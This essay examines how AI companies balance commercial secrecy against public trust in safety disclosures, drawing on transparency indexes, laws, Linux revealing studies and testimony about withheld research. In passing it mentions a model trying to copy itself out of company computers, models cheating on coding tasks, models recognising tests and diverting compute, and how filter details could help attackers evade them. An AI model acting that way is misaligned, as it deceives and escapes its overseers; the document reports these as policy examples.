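# What AI companies publish about safety and what they keep secret: commercial secrecy and public trust

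## What AI companies can publish, share in confidence or keep secret

The staff of the few companies that build the world's most capable AI systems know far more about the dangers of those systems than outsiders do. Anthropic (the maker of Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Meta (Llama) each publish some of that knowledge in research papers and in long documents about particular models. They share some in confidence with governments and outside testers, and keep the rest secret. Partial openness is the practice of deliberately publishing some kinds of information while keeping other kinds secret or confidential.

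People who worry about safety and rivals trying to catch up often want the same facts about an AI company. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, give the example of what share of its computing power a company devotes to using AI internally. Knowing this share would help outsiders judge how fast the automation of AI research is going, but a competitor could also infer the company's strategy from it and might speed up in response. Whether a company can keep such facts secret and still deserve the public's trust depends a good deal on which facts they are and who else gets to see them.

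### How a frontier model is built, tested and sold

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its core is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers start with nearly random weights. They run enormous amounts of text and other data through the network on specialised chips, and a training program repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network predicts the data well. Further training on worked examples and scored attempts at tasks turns the network into an assistant that follows instructions but refuses some. Staff and sometimes outsiders then test how capable and how dangerous the model is. The company adds safeguards, such as filters that detect forbidden requests, and sells access to the model. Customers usually pay by subscription or per unit of text, and they receive the model's answers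 but not a copy of the model.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's figures from the prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public in 2026. The company spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity in 2025 and took in $4.6 billion in revenue. Anyone with a copy of the weights could run the finished model without having paid to train it. Developers find a good training recipe (the choice of data, the order of the stages and the many small settings) through experiments, most of which fail, and a rival who had the recipe could skip them. Anthropic warned investors that hackers, foreign states or its own employees might take its models and other intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

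Companies keep learning about a model's safety after they start selling it. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports that the company conceded in the same filing that some of a model's abilities may be discovered only once customers are using it.

### The kinds of information at issue

Companies guard their models' weights most closely. Unusually, this secrecy serves both commerce and safety, because a thief could sell the model and remove its safeguards. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve company safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that eleven include commitments to protect weights from theft.

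Companies keep their training methods and data nearly as secret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about building, testing and distributing their main models. The average was about 40, and companies disclosed among the least about training data and computing power. AI21 Labs published the amount of computation behind its model in 2024 but no longer did so in 2025. Outsiders have reasons to want information about training data other than to copy the product. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists several: the data may contain child sexual abuse material, an attacker may have poisoned it, or the developer may have taken it without the owners' consent.

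Many models also produce a chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Safety researchers value the raw text because it sometimes shows a model planning to cheat on a task. But rivals can train their own models to imitate it, so several developers show customers only a summary. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report their models' scores on tests of whether the chain of thought is faithful and open to monitoring, which they could do without releasing the text.

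Safety methods come from safety research, which aims to find, measure or reduce the harm an AI system may do. Capabilities research aims to make systems able to do more, or to do it at lower cost. In practice the two overlap. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers made chatbots less likely to produce abuse, and also made them pleasant enough to sell. A finding that helps both safety and capabilities is called a dual-use result, as is one that helps both defenders and attackers. Charnock and colleagues also distinguish between kinds of safety method. Describing techniques that shape a model's general behaviour during training seldom exposes a weakness, but the details of a particular filter or monitoring system may show an attacker how to get past it.

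Companies publish evaluation results more readily than other safety information, but often in a form that is of little use to outsiders. Wan and colleagues found that developers tend to report scores with limited detail about method, and that none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Without that information, readers cannot tell whether a model scored well because it is capable or because it was trained on the answers.

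Incident reports record what has gone wrong, for example a model that tried to copy itself out of the company's computers. Under SB 53, a 2025 California law, large developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and sooner if lives are at risk. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), these reports are exempt from the state's public records act, so journalists cannot use that act to obtain them. State officials may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government.

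The last category, a company's internal assessments of risk, includes two types of document. A system card (some companies say "model card") accompanies a model and reports its tests, limits and safeguards. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the law firm ZwillGen, publishing one can satisfy SB 53's requirement of a transparency report at each release. A risk report is a periodic document in which a company argues how much danger its models pose and why it is continuing its work. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, a risk report appears every three to six months, even if there is no new model, and can cover models that the company uses only internally. The August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), bases its case about misaligned models (models that pursue goals their makers did not intend) on eight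 main claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It then lists ways the case could fail, including the possibility that models recognise tests as tests more often than the company believes.

Charnock and colleagues favour a regular schedule because a document tied to a product launch can easily leave out a model that the company uses internally to write code and run experiments.

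### Trade secrets and information hazards

Much of this material can qualify as a trade secret. The U.S. Code applies the term to financial, business, scientific or technical information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The information must also have economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The definition makes no exception for safety information, so a list of a model's failures might qualify just as a training recipe might. The law protects trade secrets against theft, bribery and espionage but permits reverse engineering and independent discovery, so a rival may study a product on sale, work out how it was made and use what it learns. A company loses the protection if it publishes the secret, but can keep it when showing the secret to a tester under a confidentiality agreement.

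An information hazard is a risk of harm from the spread of true information. Unlike the loss from a leaked trade secret, which falls mainly on its owner, this harm can fall on anyone. Examples range from the exact wording that defeats a safeguard, which is a small hazard, to a workable route to a new biological weapon, which is a very large one. Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes for models that could stand in for the rare specialists such a weapon would need, and to share that material with policymakers.

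### Audiences and timing

Competitors can read anything an AI company publishes for citizens. Governments, contracted evaluators and employees can promise to keep what a company tells them confidential, and sharing in confidence depends on such promises. But the fewer people who see the information, the more everyone else has to rely on someone's word. Bommasani and colleagues accept that disclosure to a government agency or a certified auditor is sometimes enough. They still think policy should often prioritize public disclosure, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm.

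Anthropic's policy gives employees different levels of access to its risk reports. At least 200 of the company's roughly 5,300 employees will see an unredacted report, and everyone with regular clearance will get a lightly redacted one. The board receives the report. Outside reviewers may also receive it, but they must not disclose details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. The public gets a more heavily redacted version.

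A company can also choose whether to release information at once, later or never. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers tell auditors and regulators straight away how an internal model is related to the ones on sale, and tell the public after a short delay, when the news is no longer of much use to a competitor. Companies can also delay the release of a model itself, as OpenAI did by releasing GPT-2 in stages during 2019. Choosing never to release a model may become more common. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers gave a clear answer when asked what companies would do with models able to carry out AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected a public release. The group was small and its answers were guesses, but people in the field evidently find the prospect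 ordinary.

Suppose a company called Tarn has developed a defence against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its maker trained it to refuse). Tarn publishes the defence, shares the transcripts of its safety tests in confidence with an outside evaluator, and keeps its training recipe secret.

| Information | Public and rivals | Contracted evaluator | Government | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
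| Jailbreak defence | At launch | Before launch, to try to break it | At launch | Safety team at once, others at launch |
| Test transcripts | Never; summary at launch | Before launch, in confidence | On request, in confidence | Testing team at once |
| Training recipe | Never | Never | Never | Training team only |

An admirer could cite the first row to call Tarn open, and a critic could cite the last to call it closed, but each would be describing only one of a dozen choices. The rows could be divided further, since Tarn might well publish how its defence works but keep the filter's exact settings secret.

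### Open research, open weights and transparency about risk

People who argue about "openness" in AI often mean different things by it. Open research means publishing methods and results in enough detail for others to check and build on them. Open release of weights means letting anyone download the trained model and run it. Outsiders can then test the model without asking permission, but the company cannot undo the release. Transparency about risk means telling people what dangers the company has found, what it has done about them and why it thinks the remaining risk is acceptable.

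A company can do any one of these without the others. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) points out that most models people call open source are released as weights alone, without the data or code behind them. On the transparency index, two developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81. Three more influential ones, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30, well below the mean for all thirteen companies. Their low scores show that a company can give its model away and still reveal little about how it made it. They don't prove that a company is silent about danger in particular, because the index also covers matters such as energy use and the treatment of data workers. Anthropic sells access to its main models and keeps the weights, but publishes risk reports.

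Meta scored highest in 2023 and lowest in 2025 among the six companies covered in all three editions of the index. The average for all companies fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Not all of that drop is new secrecy, because Wan and colleagues changed many of the questions between those editions and had to gather the information on six companies themselves.

For most of the 2010s, AI researchers in companies published by default, much as university researchers did, and they often released code as well. Companies now choose which work to publish. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* gives two explanations for the change. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, expected that within a few years everyone would see the open release of powerful AI as unwise. Other observers noted that companies became secretive at about the time their models began to be economically useful, when secrecy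 let them capture more of the value. The published record is a poor guide to how far the change has gone, because it leaves out papers that companies never submitted. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), which covers 11 years of papers from five leading conferences, found that published papers became better documented, but it also suggests that industry may have become more reluctant to publish the work closest to products.

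## The argument that commercial secrecy and public trust can coexist

A company that picks which facts to publish will be tempted to pick the flattering ones, and outsiders know it. Anyone who thinks such a company can still win the public's trust has to explain why its publications are more than advertising. The explanation rests on four premises:

1. What outsiders need in order to judge a company's safety overlaps little with what its rivals could exploit.
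2. Publishing that part costs the company less than it gains.
3. Outsiders can check what the company publishes, and can learn whether what it withholds would change the conclusion.
4. Checked disclosures, repeated over time, raise trust.

So a company can keep its commercial secrets and become trusted.

Tarn, the imaginary company, has a new defence against jailbreaks. Someone deciding whether to rely on it wants to know how often attacks get through and how hard the testers tried. A rival would rather have the training recipe, which contains neither piece of information (premise 1). Publishing the failure rate embarrasses Tarn somewhat but wins it customers who care about safety (premise 2). An outside evaluator repeats the attacks, reads the confidential transcripts and reports whether anything in them contradicts Tarn's summary (premise 3). If the evaluator finds the summaries accurate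 for five models in a row, people will believe the sixth summary more readily (premise 4).

### The case for the premises

Bommasani and colleagues carefully defend premises 1 and 2. They accept that transparency can conflict with trade secrets, security and other values. But they "strongly believe" that AI companies have not yet reached the Pareto frontier, the point at which getting more of one value means giving up some of another. If they are right, companies can tell the public more while revealing few or no trade secrets.

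Competitors already know some of what a company could release. Staff have already written down much of the rest for internal use, so publishing it takes little extra work. A company can also describe a risk in general terms without helping attackers, especially if researchers have already demonstrated the same risk in other models. If a fact is too sensitive for the public, the company can give it to the government, provided officials keep it secure.

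This claim is plausible, but Bommasani and colleagues infer it from the immaturity of the field and do not measure how much any particular disclosure would harm a company. The low scores on the transparency index show that companies could disclose more, but not that they could do so without harm. A company also can't be sure what its competitors know, and a cautious lawyer will assume that they know nothing. Once companies have published everything they can with little harm to themselves, further disclosure will start to hurt them, and the claim will no longer hold.

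The best example of disclosure that costs a company little money comes from Anthropic. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei, the company's chief executive, said that its work on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a neural network) had no commercial value for about the first four years, and that the company published all of it. This fits premise 1 well, but it is weaker evidence about what a company will do once safety work becomes commercially valuable. Amodei added that commercial uses for interpretability were just coming into view.

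Even harmless disclosures take work. In a passage that Lockwood reproduces in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, Amodei writes that Anthropic's system cards often run to hundreds of pages and take effort the company could have spent on pursuing "maximal commercial advantage". Premise 2 therefore requires that companies gain something in return for this work. Bommasani and colleagues expect a "race to the top" if someone verifies the disclosures, because a company that can show it followed good practice is less exposed to lawsuits, and a rival that cuts corners stands out.

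Anthropic uses the same phrase for a slightly different process, in which rivals imitate one another. In a review of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped the policy would prompt other developers to introduce similar ones. This would also help Anthropic commercially, since precautions are less of a handicap when competitors take them too.

Anthropic says the hope partly came true. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic publishing its first version in September 2023, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later began to require such documents. Anthropic also says it had expected its thresholds (levels of ability at which stricter safeguards apply) to produce agreement about when models had become dangerous, but its own tests often failed to show whether a model had crossed one.

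It is hard to say how much Anthropic caused the imitation, because the Biden administration and the G7 were also pressing companies to publish safety information. *Don’t rely on a race to the top* points out that Meta's framework came 17 months after Anthropic's, and distinguishes creating pressure to be safer from making sure that nobody acts unsafely. Companies can also imitate weaker commitments. Anthropic's 2026 revision separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and set public goals that are not hard commitments. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, welcomes the candour but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

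The same revision offers one way to satisfy premise 3. In some circumstances, outside experts will read a risk report with few or no redactions and publicly review the company's reasoning. When Anthropic announced this in February 2026, its models did not yet require such a review, but the company was running pilots. GovAI notes that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

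Common sense supports premise 4. Just as a bank lends more readily to someone who has repaid several loans, people have some reason to believe a company's good news if its bad news has repeatedly proved accurate.

### Selective revealing

The idea that a firm can profit by giving away some of its knowledge is older than the present AI industry. Business researchers call this selective revealing. A firm weighs the commercial benefits and risks of disclosing each piece of knowledge, and gives up its protection where the benefits are greater. The term comes from Joachim Henkel's *Selective revealing in open innovation processes* (2006), a study of embedded Linux, which is the free operating system Linux adapted for devices such as network equipment and machine controls. Commercial firms write most of the code. Linux's licence, the GPL, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to make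 the modified code available to the recipients, so a firm's improvements can easily reach its competitors.

For *Munich/MIT Survey*, Henkel and Tins (2004) posted links to an online survey on websites and mailing lists and collected 268 valid responses between November 2003 and March 2004. The respondents were individual developers who chose to take part, and about a quarter were hobbyists or worked at universities and other non-profit bodies. Henkel and Tins asked them to consider only code that would be useful to others and to estimate what share of it their firm freely revealed.

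Developers at commercial firms put the share at 49% on average, Henkel and Tins report in their summary of the results. The average was 57.5% at software companies and 45.5% at hardware makers. Individual answers ranged from 1% to 100%, and half of the hardware respondents gave a figure of about a third or less. More than a third of the respondents at firms did not answer the question, so the well-known figure of "about half" is based on 125 people's estimates.

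About two thirds of respondents at firms said their employer revealed code because the licence required it. Around 60% said other developers fixed bugs and shared the fixes, and a similar share said the firm wanted to look like a good member of the open-source community. But just over half called the loss of competitive advantage an important or very important reason for secrecy. Henkel (2004) found in *Patterns of Free Revealing* that firms routinely protected code while complying with the licence. They could release it late, give it only to paying customers, or ship drivers (programs that let an operating system work a piece of hardware) in a form that computers can run but people cannot easily read. In the 2006 study, he concluded that the conflict between the benefits and downsides of openness "appears manageable".

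This evidence supports premise 2 less than it seems to, because the licence obliged most of the earlier respondents to disclose their code and let them choose only when. Henkel, Schöberl and Alexy (2014) acknowledge this in a footnote to *The emergence of openness*. Their new study surveyed makers of computer components, who were free to keep their Linux drivers secret. They approached 192 firms, of which 74 replied and 67 gave complete answers. Of those 67, 24 revealed all their drivers, 22 revealed some and 21 revealed none.

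Customers had started the change. They expected anything written for Linux to be open, and one American manager said that if the firm stopped providing the code, customers would be "on the phone in five minutes". Many firms liked the results and revealed more. But Henkel and colleagues also found that openness appealed particularly to firms whose technology was behind the best, because they had less to lose. The researchers thought it rational for a firm to reveal nothing if the driver was what set its product apart. If AI companies resemble component makers in this respect, the leading developers have the weakest commercial reasons to be open.

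Henkel and Tins observe that customers rarely prefer one device to another because of its operating system. A firm could therefore give away half its code and keep what people were paying for. Premise 1 is, in effect, that safety information is similarly peripheral to an AI company's business. The Linux studies are not evidence for or against premises 3 and 4, because anyone who received the code could run it to see whether it worked and did not have to trust the firm that wrote it.

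### Rival positions

Some developers think AI companies should publish nearly everything. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, releases its OLMo models along with the training data, code, logs and copies of the model from different stages of training. Ai2's *Open research is the key to unlocking safer AI* (2024) argues that nobody can make a model safe without understanding what it has learned, and that researchers who see only a closed model's answers will never gain that understanding. If they report a jailbreak, the company can patch it, but such patches fix one narrow behaviour at a time and often don't last. The researchers also have no record of what the company did with their report.

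This position denies premise 1. If outsiders need the data and the code to judge a model, they need what a rival would want, and no division of the material will satisfy one group without helping the other. The disagreement is about what counts as judging safety. Someone can measure how often Tarn's filter fails without seeing training data, but it is much harder to establish from a model's answers that it has no dangerous ability its testers failed to elicit. Acting on this view also costs Ai2 less than it would cost most developers, because Ai2 does not depend on selling access to its models.

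People who want to publish very little also deny premise 1, for nearly the opposite reason. They fear that knowledge about AI, including much of what is called safety research, helps developers build powerful systems sooner, leaving less time to learn how to control them. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, adopted a policy of keeping most new research private by default. Anthropic has accepted part of this reasoning. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company generally does not publish capabilities research because it does not want to speed up progress. Anthropic also trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public.

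Anthropic's answer is to withhold capabilities research and publish safety research, which works only if someone can tell the two apart. The company concedes that methods for making models helpful and honest are often "economically valuable". Training on people's ratings helped to sell chatbots, but Anthropic still counts it as real safety research, arguing that later safety methods depended on it. A strict advocate of secrecy would add that premise 2 is about the wrong harms, because a paper can benefit the company that publishes it and still leave everyone else worse off by hastening a dangerous system. But rivals may well discover the same thing within months, and a safety method that stays secret protects only one company's users.

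The remaining position is that the law should require disclosure instead of leaving it to companies. Its supporters deny that premise 2 holds for every company and every fact. Publishing may be profitable for a company that advertises its caution and has good results to report. It is less likely to be profitable for a careless company, or for a careful one with bad results, and those are the cases in which the public most needs to know.

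Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* gives two examples of voluntary reporting that fell short. Google had promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing information about its safety tests. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Google's defenders reply that the promise did not specify when a report had to appear, but companies that write their own promises can leave out such deadlines.

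Anthropic, the company most associated with the race to the top, also wants more than voluntary openness. In June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that even existing transparency laws were insufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that such laws were right while the risks were still vague, because they would produce the evidence for more targeted rules. He now wants qualified third parties to test the most powerful models for four kinds of danger, and the government to be able to block a release. Anthropic's companion proposal, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would require developers to publish summaries of their test results as well.

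A legal duty to disclose can make premise 2 true by penalising silence, without abolishing commercial secrets. Henkel reached a related result in a mathematical model of two firms that need the same two technologies but value them differently. Compulsory revealing can give both firms better products and higher profits than secrecy does, although the model also has outcomes in which firms reveal voluntarily. In the United States, though, the constitutional protection of free speech limits what the law can require. Bommasani and colleagues note that courts are more likely to uphold a duty to disclose plain facts than a duty to disclose subjective judgements. A test score is a plain fact, but most people want to know whether the company thinks its model is safe enough to release, which is a judgement.

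### Being trusted and deserving trust

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion may not follow, because "trusted" can mean two things. Trust is an audience's willingness to rely on someone, while trustworthiness is whether that person deserves it. Premise 4 concerns only the audience. It would be true if people felt reassured whenever an auditor visited, whatever the auditor found, and a company could then become trusted by arranging many visits. To conclude that the company deserves trust, we need to add the premise that people's trust rises when the checks go well and falls when they go badly. Bommasani and colleagues mention a related worry among scholars about "transparency washing", in which disclosure replaces real improvement.

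Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled global warming with considerable accuracy, while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain. In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, published a booklet that played down the danger. Six months earlier, an engineer had told the institute's own task force that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Readers who believed the booklet put their trust in people who did not deserve it. Conversely, a careful company that keeps its precautions secret may deserve more trust than it gets.

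The public can also have good reason to believe a company's reports without having reason to be comfortable with its decisions. Tarn, for example, could report truthfully that its next model might help someone build a biological weapon, and then release the model anyway.

There is another gap between premise 3 and the conclusion. Under premise 3, outsiders can learn *whether* the withheld material would change their view, and sometimes it would. Suppose the evaluator discovers that Tarn's secret training recipe included the same attacks that Tarn later used to test its defence. The published failure rate is then nearly worthless, and explaining why would reveal some of what Tarn most wants to keep from its rivals. Tarn can reveal enough of the recipe to explain the problem, or run new tests with attacks that were not in the recipe. If it does neither, it can keep its secret, but people no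 longer have good reason to rely on the published rate.

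## Reasons for withholding safety research, and whether they can be told apart

Suppose an AI company's researchers find a way to stop its model from cheating on programming tasks, and a year later the company still hasn't published the method. It may be keeping the method from rivals, who could use it to sell better coding models. It may fear that someone would use the details to do harm. It may not want customers or lawmakers to learn how badly the model used to cheat. Or the researchers may have moved on to the next model and never written the paper.

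All four reasons look the same from outside, but they have different implications for premise 1, that what outsiders need overlaps little with what rivals could exploit. If Tarn ran out of time, it could publish the method with some extra staff work. If rivals would gain from the method, it is both safety research and a trade secret, which counts against the premise.

### Four reasons and the evidence for each

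A company is protecting its commercial lead when it would publish the finding if no competitor could use it. Signs of this motive are that the company shows the work in confidence to a university or a government but not to a competitor's safety team, and that it stops caring about the secret once competitors have caught up. It is probably also using the finding in its own products, since an unused method gives it little advantage.

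A company is withholding a finding to prevent the harm that publishing it could cause if it would do so even without competitors. Such a company would want to warn everyone who could defend against the danger, including competitors whose models might have the same weakness. It would also limit access among its own staff, and would keep quiet even when publishing would have brought it prestige or customers. But any company can claim this reason and refuse to describe the danger because describing it would spread it. An outside expert who reads the finding in confidence could say whether the danger is real.

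A company may withhold a finding to avoid embarrassment or regulation. Outsiders cannot infer this motive from one missing paper, but they can from a lopsided record, in which the company runs the same kind of test many times, publishes the reassuring results, and withholds the alarming ones or delays them until a fix is ready. To see this pattern, outsiders need to know which tests the company ran, including those it never reported.

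Sometimes other evidence reveals years later why a company withheld safety findings. *On closed-door AI safety research* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how General Motors knew that a weak ignition switch could shut off a car's engine and disable its airbags, but recalled some 2.5 million vehicles only about ten years later. Rival carmakers could have made little use of that information except in advertising against General Motors.

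A company may leave safety research unpublished simply because drafting, checking and clearing a paper would take more staff time than it thinks the paper is worth. If so, the unpublished work will be mostly minor, it will include flattering and unflattering results about equally often, and the researchers will gladly share rough notes with anyone who asks. A finished paper that has waited six months for approval needs another explanation. The staff time required can also hide other motives, because a paper takes longer to clear if it worries the lawyers.

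Real decisions mix these reasons. Simon Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a message in which Ilya Sutskever argued that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to building advanced AI, in case an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware used that science to build an unsafe system. Until then, he thought OpenAI should share everything, which would help with recruitment. A company that followed this plan would start sharing less at about the time its science became valuable, so outsiders could not tell from the timing whether it feared harm or wanted to protect its lead.

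### When publication does harm

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether the world would be better off if AI developers were more open, leaving aside whether the developers would profit. He treats openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as separate choices. He thinks almost any of them would do good in the near term, because more people could use what already exists. He worries about the period just before someone builds a system far more capable than people.

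If every developer has the same algorithms and code by then, they will differ only in computing power and data, and the leader's margin will be thin. Bostrom gives the example of a control method that takes six months to design and test after everything else works. A developer with a two-year lead can wait that long and stay ahead, but one with a one-month lead will lose it by waiting, possibly to someone less careful. The more competitors there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without the safeguard. The same problem arises if the safeguard makes the system run a hundred times slower.

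Bostrom also thinks openness can help safety. Developers can more easily fool themselves about how safe their system is than about how capable it is, because they get more objective feedback about capability. Outside critics may therefore help safety work more than capabilities work. He concludes that sharing safety techniques "seems unambiguously good" if developers can do it without giving away much else. That condition is close to premise 1, and he does not try to show that it holds. He also expected safety work to be fairly open regardless, which now looks too hopeful.

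His argument about racing makes companies' motives harder to judge. If a lead over rivals gives a careful developer time to be careful, protecting that lead helps prevent harm, so a company can describe ordinary commercial secrecy as a precaution. That description is credible if the company sometimes gives up some of its lead, for example by delaying a model to finish a safeguard while rivals catch up, but much less credible if it always releases as soon as it can.

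Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask a narrower question: when people could misuse a piece of research, does publishing it lead to more misuse or less? Attackers and defenders can read the same paper, so the answer depends on what each can do with it. On their account, publication tends to favour defenders when:

- attackers already have the knowledge or would soon find it themselves, and defenders would not;
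- attackers would need a lot of further skill, money or equipment to use it;
- knowing how an attack works helps people build a defence, and knowing the defence does not help attackers get round it;
- publication brings more people to work on a defence;
- an effective defence is possible;
- the defence can reach everyone who needs it quickly and cheaply.

Flaws in ordinary software meet most of these conditions. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it to users, so researchers who find flaws tend to warn the maker first and publish afterwards. Mechanical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was for each building to stop using master keys. Publishing designs for uranium centrifuges is worse still, because they help people make a bomb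 but don't help anyone protect against one.

Shevlane and Dafoe think that many misuses of AI are harder to defend against than software flaws. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no software update can stop people from recognising one another by voice. Software that detects AI output is of limited help, because attackers can train a model to evade it. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases. They also argue that researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, rather than excuse publication on the grounds that someone else will soon publish the same thing.

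A company that fears its research could cause harm can still publish part of it. Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it, and who they are depends on what the company releases. A scientific insight mostly helps strong research groups, working code helps weaker ones, and trained weights help anyone who could not afford the training.

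The framework covers deliberate misuse and leaves out the other benefits of publishing, but outsiders can use it to judge a company that cites harm as its reason for withholding research. A new jailbreak against a model that runs on the company's own computers resembles a software flaw, because the company can change its filter for every customer at once. The company has a good reason to hide the exact wording until it makes that change, and a weaker reason afterwards. If anyone can download the weights, the company cannot update the copies, so the reason lasts longer. Harm is a weaker reason to hide how often jailbreaks succeed, because an attacker can do very little with a percentage.

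Stated reasons still deserve some suspicion. In 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2, citing the risk of mass-produced fake text. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, criticised the delay, saying such models were not dangerous. He later published his own team's model in full, arguing that such models did carry dangers and that this was a reason to be more open.

### The argument about safety hoarding

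Safety hoarding means withholding important safety research for commercial or reputational gain. The term covers research withheld to protect a competitive lead or avoid embarrassment or regulation, but not research withheld to prevent harm or save staff time. The LessWrong post, written by someone then in a training programme for AI safety researchers, explains why a company's leaders, lawyers and publicists might hoard research.

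Business customers want reliable models, so a company gains if it alone knows how to make them reliable. If governments later tighten the rules, a company with unpublished methods can comply quickly while its competitors struggle. A company that expects the public to care more about safety in a few years may also save its best results until then, when they will make a bigger impression. It also has a reason to withhold a method that works but costs too much to use, because if it published the method, people would ask why its own models did without it. An auditor could check for this by asking to see methods that worked in tests but that the company neither uses nor publishes.

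The author thinks most safety work probably goes unpublished for mundane reasons. Good papers take a long time to write, and teams under pressure to finish the next model apply their findings first. Much of the work is engineering that the teams don't consider novel enough to publish. There are also decent reasons to withhold work deliberately. A working jailbreak may help criminals, and an early result may cause a false alarm. Some researchers also worry that a model trained on papers about misbehaving AI will learn to misbehave.

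The evidence about what companies do comes mostly from a few current and former employees. Calvin French-Owen, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that most of its safety work went unpublished and that the company should do more to publish it. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said that the company did publish most of its work relevant to existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). They may both be right, since French-Owen had mostly seen work on practical dangers such as abuse and hate speech. But Gao also warned that other employees might feel more pressure, and Steven Adler, who had left the company, reported resistance on several projects that drew attention to existential risk.

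A former policy researcher at OpenAI told the post's author that getting approval to publish had become harder over the years, especially for a paper that described a problem without offering a solution. Another former employee said the company's Superalignment team had been mostly free to publish. That team, which OpenAI later disbanded, worked on controlling AI more capable than people. Former Google DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times that their company had grown wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals.

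Anthropic's staff gave a milder account. One researcher said in late 2023 that Anthropic's policy was to publish safety research even if doing so hurt the company commercially, though it did not publish everything. Another said more recently that researchers were generally very free to publish, and that teams weighed how useful a paper would be against the effort of writing it.

This testimony suggests that OpenAI withholds safety research for fear of embarrassment, Google DeepMind because of embarrassment and competition, and Anthropic mostly because writing it up takes effort. The comparison is weak evidence because the Anthropic researchers still worked there when they spoke, while most of the critics of the other two companies had left. Former employees can speak more freely and are more likely to have a grievance. Nobody spoke about Meta. The author is confident that the leading companies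 withhold some safety research, but much less confident about why.

One reader of the post objected that customers have little reason to pay for a lower risk of catastrophe. As with climate change, everyone bears the risk whichever company they buy from, so a company wins few sales by hoarding research on it. If so, companies have a commercial motive to withhold only research on everyday faults. The post's author replied that everyday faults and catastrophic risks are hard to separate. A model that diverts computing power to its own unauthorised tasks is a nuisance to a business and may also be a sign of something much worse. The objection seems right about research useful only for studying catastrophes. But a company has a different motive for hiding that research, because a paper on how its product might kill everyone is bad publicity.

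### Why self-driving car companies keep crash data

The post's author found a parallel in self-driving car companies, which rarely share records of crashes and near-crashes beyond the little that regulators demand. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations during 2023 to find out why. Most were engineers or researchers at carmakers and self-driving companies, and one was a professor. Each interview lasted 50 to 90 minutes, and the researchers grouped the ideas that came up into themes.

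All the interviewees agreed that sharing would be useful. One complained that many test cars drive around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data over and over. The interviewees did not see privacy as the main obstacle, although other studies often cite it. Most already blurred the faces of people on the road, and Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that privacy may be just an excuse. Such evidence can separate a stated reason from a real one, because it shows that the companies had largely solved the problem that was supposed to stop them from sharing.

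Companies withheld crash data because it reveals how they work. A competitor who studied it could learn what the company counts as dangerous, how it builds its machine-learning systems and where its cars tend to fail. For example, one interviewee's team searched its recordings for people lying on the ground, because a cyclist or motorcyclist hit hard by a car will probably end up there. A competitor with the labelled data could copy this method. Such knowledge is also expensive to produce. An interviewee at one company called data "the new gold", and another company had employed 600 or 700 people to label it. Crash data also raises awkward questions about who is liable for a crash.

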